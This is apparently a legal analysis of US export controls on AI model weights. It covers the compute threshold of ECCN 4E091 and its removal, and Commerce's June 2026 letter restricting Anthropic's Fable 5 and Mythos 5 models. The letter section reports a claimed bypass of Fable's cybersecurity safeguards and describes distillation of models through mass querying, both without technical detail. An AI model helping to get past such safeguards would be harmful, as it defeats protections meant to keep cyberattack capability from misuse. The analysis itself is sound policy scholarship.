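BIS defended the threshold as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Research showed that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power tend to perform better. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with around 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. Weaker models were already available around the world, so controlling them would achieve little.

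A compute threshold is practical for export classification because developers set a computing budget before they train, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a license. They can also check the total against their own records without predicting what customers will do with the model. A test of dangerous capabilities would be closer to the government's concern, but its result comes only after training and can depend heavily on how well the test is done.

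Every numerical threshold separates some items that are nearly alike, so the sharpness of this one is a weak objection to it. The first two models in the table fall on opposite sides of the line, but they differ only in that one was trained on 13 percent more data, which would hardly make it noticeably more useful to an army. The USML similarly separates guns at .50 caliber, though slightly smaller guns are also dangerous.

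Specialized models are a more serious problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. Training such a model with 10^10 parameters on 10^12 tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered it, but would have covered a much larger model trained only on novels if that model exceeded the threshold.

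Better training methods also weaken the proxy, because the link between compute and performance holds only while the architecture stays the same. If developers learned to reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 10^25 operations could do what BIS feared from one trained with 10^26. Some models also improve by doing more computation when they answer a question, and the threshold did not count those operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

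Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models. BIS noted that leading developers were scaling up training several-fold each year. If the largest training runs tripled every year, a frontier model from January 2025 would have used only a ninth of the computing power of the largest runs two years later. The exemption tied to open-weight models would offset this only if open models kept up. BIS wrote in its first announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26, which left room to change the threshold. How many models were above it by late 2026 is uncertain, because developers of closed models often do not disclose their training compute.

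Compute is therefore a useful first filter for finding the largest general-purpose models, but a poor measure of military relevance.

### From non-enforcement to removal

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* recounts that outside critics had argued the restrictions were too broad and would let foreign competitors fill the gap. Both sets of complaints apply more to the worldwide limits on chips than to the entry for weights. The firm noted that BIS had not specifically addressed weights or indicated whether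 controls on them would return in another form.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The announcement did not repeal anything, however, so 4E091 stayed in the regulations.

On the same day, the agency issued guidance on training models for military users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries, including China, or in Macau. As Akin Gump summarized it, three activities may require a license if a company knows that the resulting model will serve such a purpose:

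- exporting chips to someone who will use them to train models for a company based in one of those places
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them in that way
- helping with the training, if the helper is a "US person"

Under this guidance, training a model for a Chinese company was a warning sign but did not by itself require a license. The supplier of the chips or services also had to know about the military or weapons use. The guidance covered the chips and services used to make a model rather than the finished weights, and its license requirement depended on the model's purpose, whereas 4E091's had depended on the model's size.

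The rule's legal status remained uncertain for another year and a half. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the May announcement. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not submitted the announcement.

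Law firms disagreed about how much this mattered. Pillsbury considered the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect and advised exporters of covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it, noting that the government has five years to pursue violations. Holland & Knight (2026) expected little practical impact, because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. These views are compatible. A company was unlikely to face a penalty soon, but it had only a press release to rely on if a later administration decided to enforce the rule.

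The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about the remote use of chips. The new rule stated that the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and removed ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Some provisions on chips survived, including a worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. The equivalent rule for weights depended on 4E091, so it no longer applies to anything.

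### What still applies to weights

No ECCN is now dedicated to model weights, but unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR. An exporter has to go through the order of review and look for an entry that fits the model. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to break into computers. A model built specifically for that purpose might fall under it. The weights of a general-purpose model are most likely EAR99.

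The removal makes a large difference for ordinary commercial exports. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American developer sending weights above the threshold to a Brazilian retailer needed a license, which BIS would presumably have denied. If the weights are EAR99, the developer normally doesn't need one. The French company's weights no longer come under US jurisdiction merely because it trained them on American-controlled chips.

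Controls based on the user and the use remain. Morrison Foerster notes that part 744 of the EAR, which contains the rules on military-intelligence and weapons uses, requires a license for "any item" that an exporter knows may serve such a purpose. That includes weights classified as EAR99. Embargoes and restrictions on named foreign companies can also apply. BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

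## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5 was a weaker version for the general public, with safeguards that limited its use for cybersecurity tasks. Customers used both models over the internet and never received the weights. Even so, the Commerce Department restricted the models under export law three days after the launch.

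### From the letter to its withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before sharing either model with any foreign national. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending a model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The requirement had no end date.

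The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes the government's version, given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable's safeguards. By his account, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

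Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that no tester had yet found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic and the government agree that someone had bypassed the safeguards in at least one case, but they disagree about how much that mattered. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. Commerce did not publish its evidence at the time, so the government's claim is hard for outsiders to assess.

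Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

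On June 30, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models in a letter quoted in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). He credited Anthropic with steps to address the risks "in close coordination with the US government" and referred to further commitments the company had made. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

### A license requirement for one company

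The June 12 document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a license for a specified kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The article calls the Anthropic letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

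The letter cited two authorities. The first, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence" use or user. The section covers only some countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the legal basis for the order, points out that Commerce applied the section to people of every foreign nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

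Commerce could answer that the section also covers the risk of diversion, such as a customer in Canada passing the item on to a Chinese intelligence agency. That reasoning works for chips, which a buyer can resell. It is weaker for Fable subscribers, who had no copy of the model to pass on, although they could share an account or forward the model's answers.

The second authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, questioned its use in a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for identifying such technology, and whether other public models had the same capability. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there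 had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Neither authority depends on an ECCN. An entry on the CCL applies to everyone who exports the items it describes, but controls under part 744 of the EAR depend on the use or the user and apply even to EAR99 items. BIS could therefore restrict two named products without restricting similar ones.

BIS had stopped enforcing ECCN 4E091 but had not yet removed it. Enforcing it would have helped Commerce little, because it did not restrict the use of a model over the internet.

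An "is informed" letter can add a license requirement, but it cannot expand the regulations' definition of an export. Whether Commerce had the power to cut off foreign users therefore depends on what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting to them.

### The weights

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, because they are the actual technology. If Anthropic sent the weights to a data center in Japan, that would be an export. Giving a Japanese engineer in San Francisco direct access to them would probably be a deemed export.

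That second conclusion depends on treating weights as technology, as BIS did when it created 4E091. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Weights resemble object code in one respect, since people run them rather than read them. If BIS classified weights as object code, even an employee's direct access to them inside the United States would not be a deemed export.

The exclusion for published technology and software would not help Anthropic here. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "plausible out" because the models were widely available. But the public could only send prompts to Fable, not obtain its weights, so Anthropic had not published them.

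This theory supports restricting Anthropic's staff and shipments of the file, but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that even this narrower restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

### The outputs

Under a second theory, each answer the model gives is the export. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of an item they cover. Rozenshtein says this arguably includes some model outputs, such as instructions that would help someone build controlled software for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives such an answer, so there is no doubt that it was released.

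The theory applies only to some answers. A soup recipe that Fable sends to a user in Lyon is not technology under the EAR, but a working design for controlled intrusion software may well be. The exclusion for published information could still apply to the design if the model only repeated something already on an open website.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Commerce did not rely on this theory. The letter named the two models but did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item the outputs would help someone make. The essay adds that future outputs did not exist yet, so Commerce may have been restricting only potential access to them.

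Rozenshtein says Commerce could defend the order's breadth as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, the only sure way to stop them from reaching foreigners would be to stop all answers. The legal question would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed. This precautionary argument is the most promising defense of a broad restriction on users, but it would require evidence that Commerce did not set out in its letter.

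### Access as a release

The third theory is that letting a foreign national use a model releases the model itself. Under the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, *§ 734.15 Release*), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing.

A Fable user sends a prompt and receives text, but does not see the weights, architecture or source code, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The section also covers releases that someone causes by using "access information", such as a password. That would matter if someone used a stolen password to download the weights, but logging in to a chatbot does not reveal them.

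BIS adopted its current definition of "release" in a 2016 rule that also revised "export" and several related terms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the agency explained then that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. A foreign visitor who watches a machine run behind glass has not received the technology for making it unless the view reveals the design. The same reasoning suggests that seeing a model's answers does not release its weights.

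BIS's treatment of cloud computing supports the same conclusion. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the agency does not consider providing cloud services to be an export. If a company in Brazil runs calculations on a server in Virginia, the server stays in the United States. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border in such cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

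The government does restrict some online services under other laws. For example, the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers a wider range of transactions than the export statute. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce probably could not interpret the EAR the same way, since they have a different statutory basis. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", a limit the export statute lacks.

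Treating access as a release could work against Commerce. If using Fable counted as receiving its technology, Anthropic could argue that it had published that technology by offering Fable to everyone. Anthropic would still have to show that users were free to pass the technology on. The release theory would explain the June 12 letter most completely, but it has the least support in the text of the EAR.

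### Access as a route to distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of prompts to a strong model and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. Commerce could argue that access to a model is equivalent to a release if it lets a rival obtain much of what the weights contain.

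The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, although this is slow and difficult. The EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make a chatbot one.

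The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies to releases inside the United States, and sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For a user in Shanghai, the better objection is that Anthropic sends no copy of the model in any form. The user receives answers, and a model trained on those answers has its own weights.

Distillation is also a poor reason for banning every user. It takes many queries, so limiting query volume or banning particular developers would address it more directly. In June 2026, the government's stated worry was cyberattacks rather than distillation.

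### A lawsuit and a bill

Legion LegalTech, a customer that sells litigation software built on Fable 5, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials.

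Commerce lifted the restriction a week later. Searches found no ruling or dismissal in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The government could now argue that the case is moot, since Legion can use the model again. Legion could reply that Commerce can still send another letter.

Congress has considered giving BIS clear power over remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the definition also appears to cover a model on a server. The definition would include a Canadian in Texas using a model hosted in Oregon.

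Baker McKenzie notes that the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle a doubt. The sponsors of the Senate version said only that current law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

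After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging its passage on June 25 in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Searches found no Senate vote since then. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses.

### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026, BIS restricted one kind of remote use without calling it an export. The interim final rule that removed 4E091 also added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license to ship advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

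Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centers.

Suppose an American company ships 2,000 H100s to a data center in Malaysia that serves local banks. If the data center's operator later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, the operator needs a license even though no chip moves. The EAR treat this change of use as a transfer within the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online stores use to suggest products.

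This approach has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because the chips are physical items that someone exported. The license requirement depends on how their holder uses them, so BIS does not have to show that computing power crosses a border. But the rule leaves a large gap, because it does not cover a foreign user of a chatbot hosted in Virginia if no one has exported the chips that run it.

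### Do such letters amount to licensing?

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing them. Critics from different political camps concluded that the letter had created such a requirement anyway.

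Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His main evidence is that OpenAI, which had received no such letter, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26 and said it had done so at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration approved, in early July. Conner argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

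The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one because companies have no clear decision to dispute. The free-market R Street Institute describes the letter as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

The letter was licensing in the narrow sense that it required an export license, but it is less certain that it created a licensing system for AI models. Such a system would normally have published criteria and apply to all developers before release. Commerce acted against one company after release and withdrew the requirement within three weeks. OpenAI might also have agreed to a limited launch for its own reasons, such as concern about misuse. Still, a developer that knows Commerce can shut down a launched product overnight has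 a strong reason to ask Commerce before release.

The framework could have reduced the uncertainty, but the White House reviewed it in August without publishing it. Sources told Axios that it excludes open models and covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term (*Scoop*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

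Before the June letter, an article in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any permitting system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The Anthropic case suggests that courts offer less protection in practice. The company complied the same evening, and Commerce lifted the order a week after the first known lawsuit.

Several critics accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Conner writes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Anthropic says it supports letting the government stop unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process. They disagree with Commerce mostly about who sets the standard, whether developers can see it in advance, and whether a court can review the decision.
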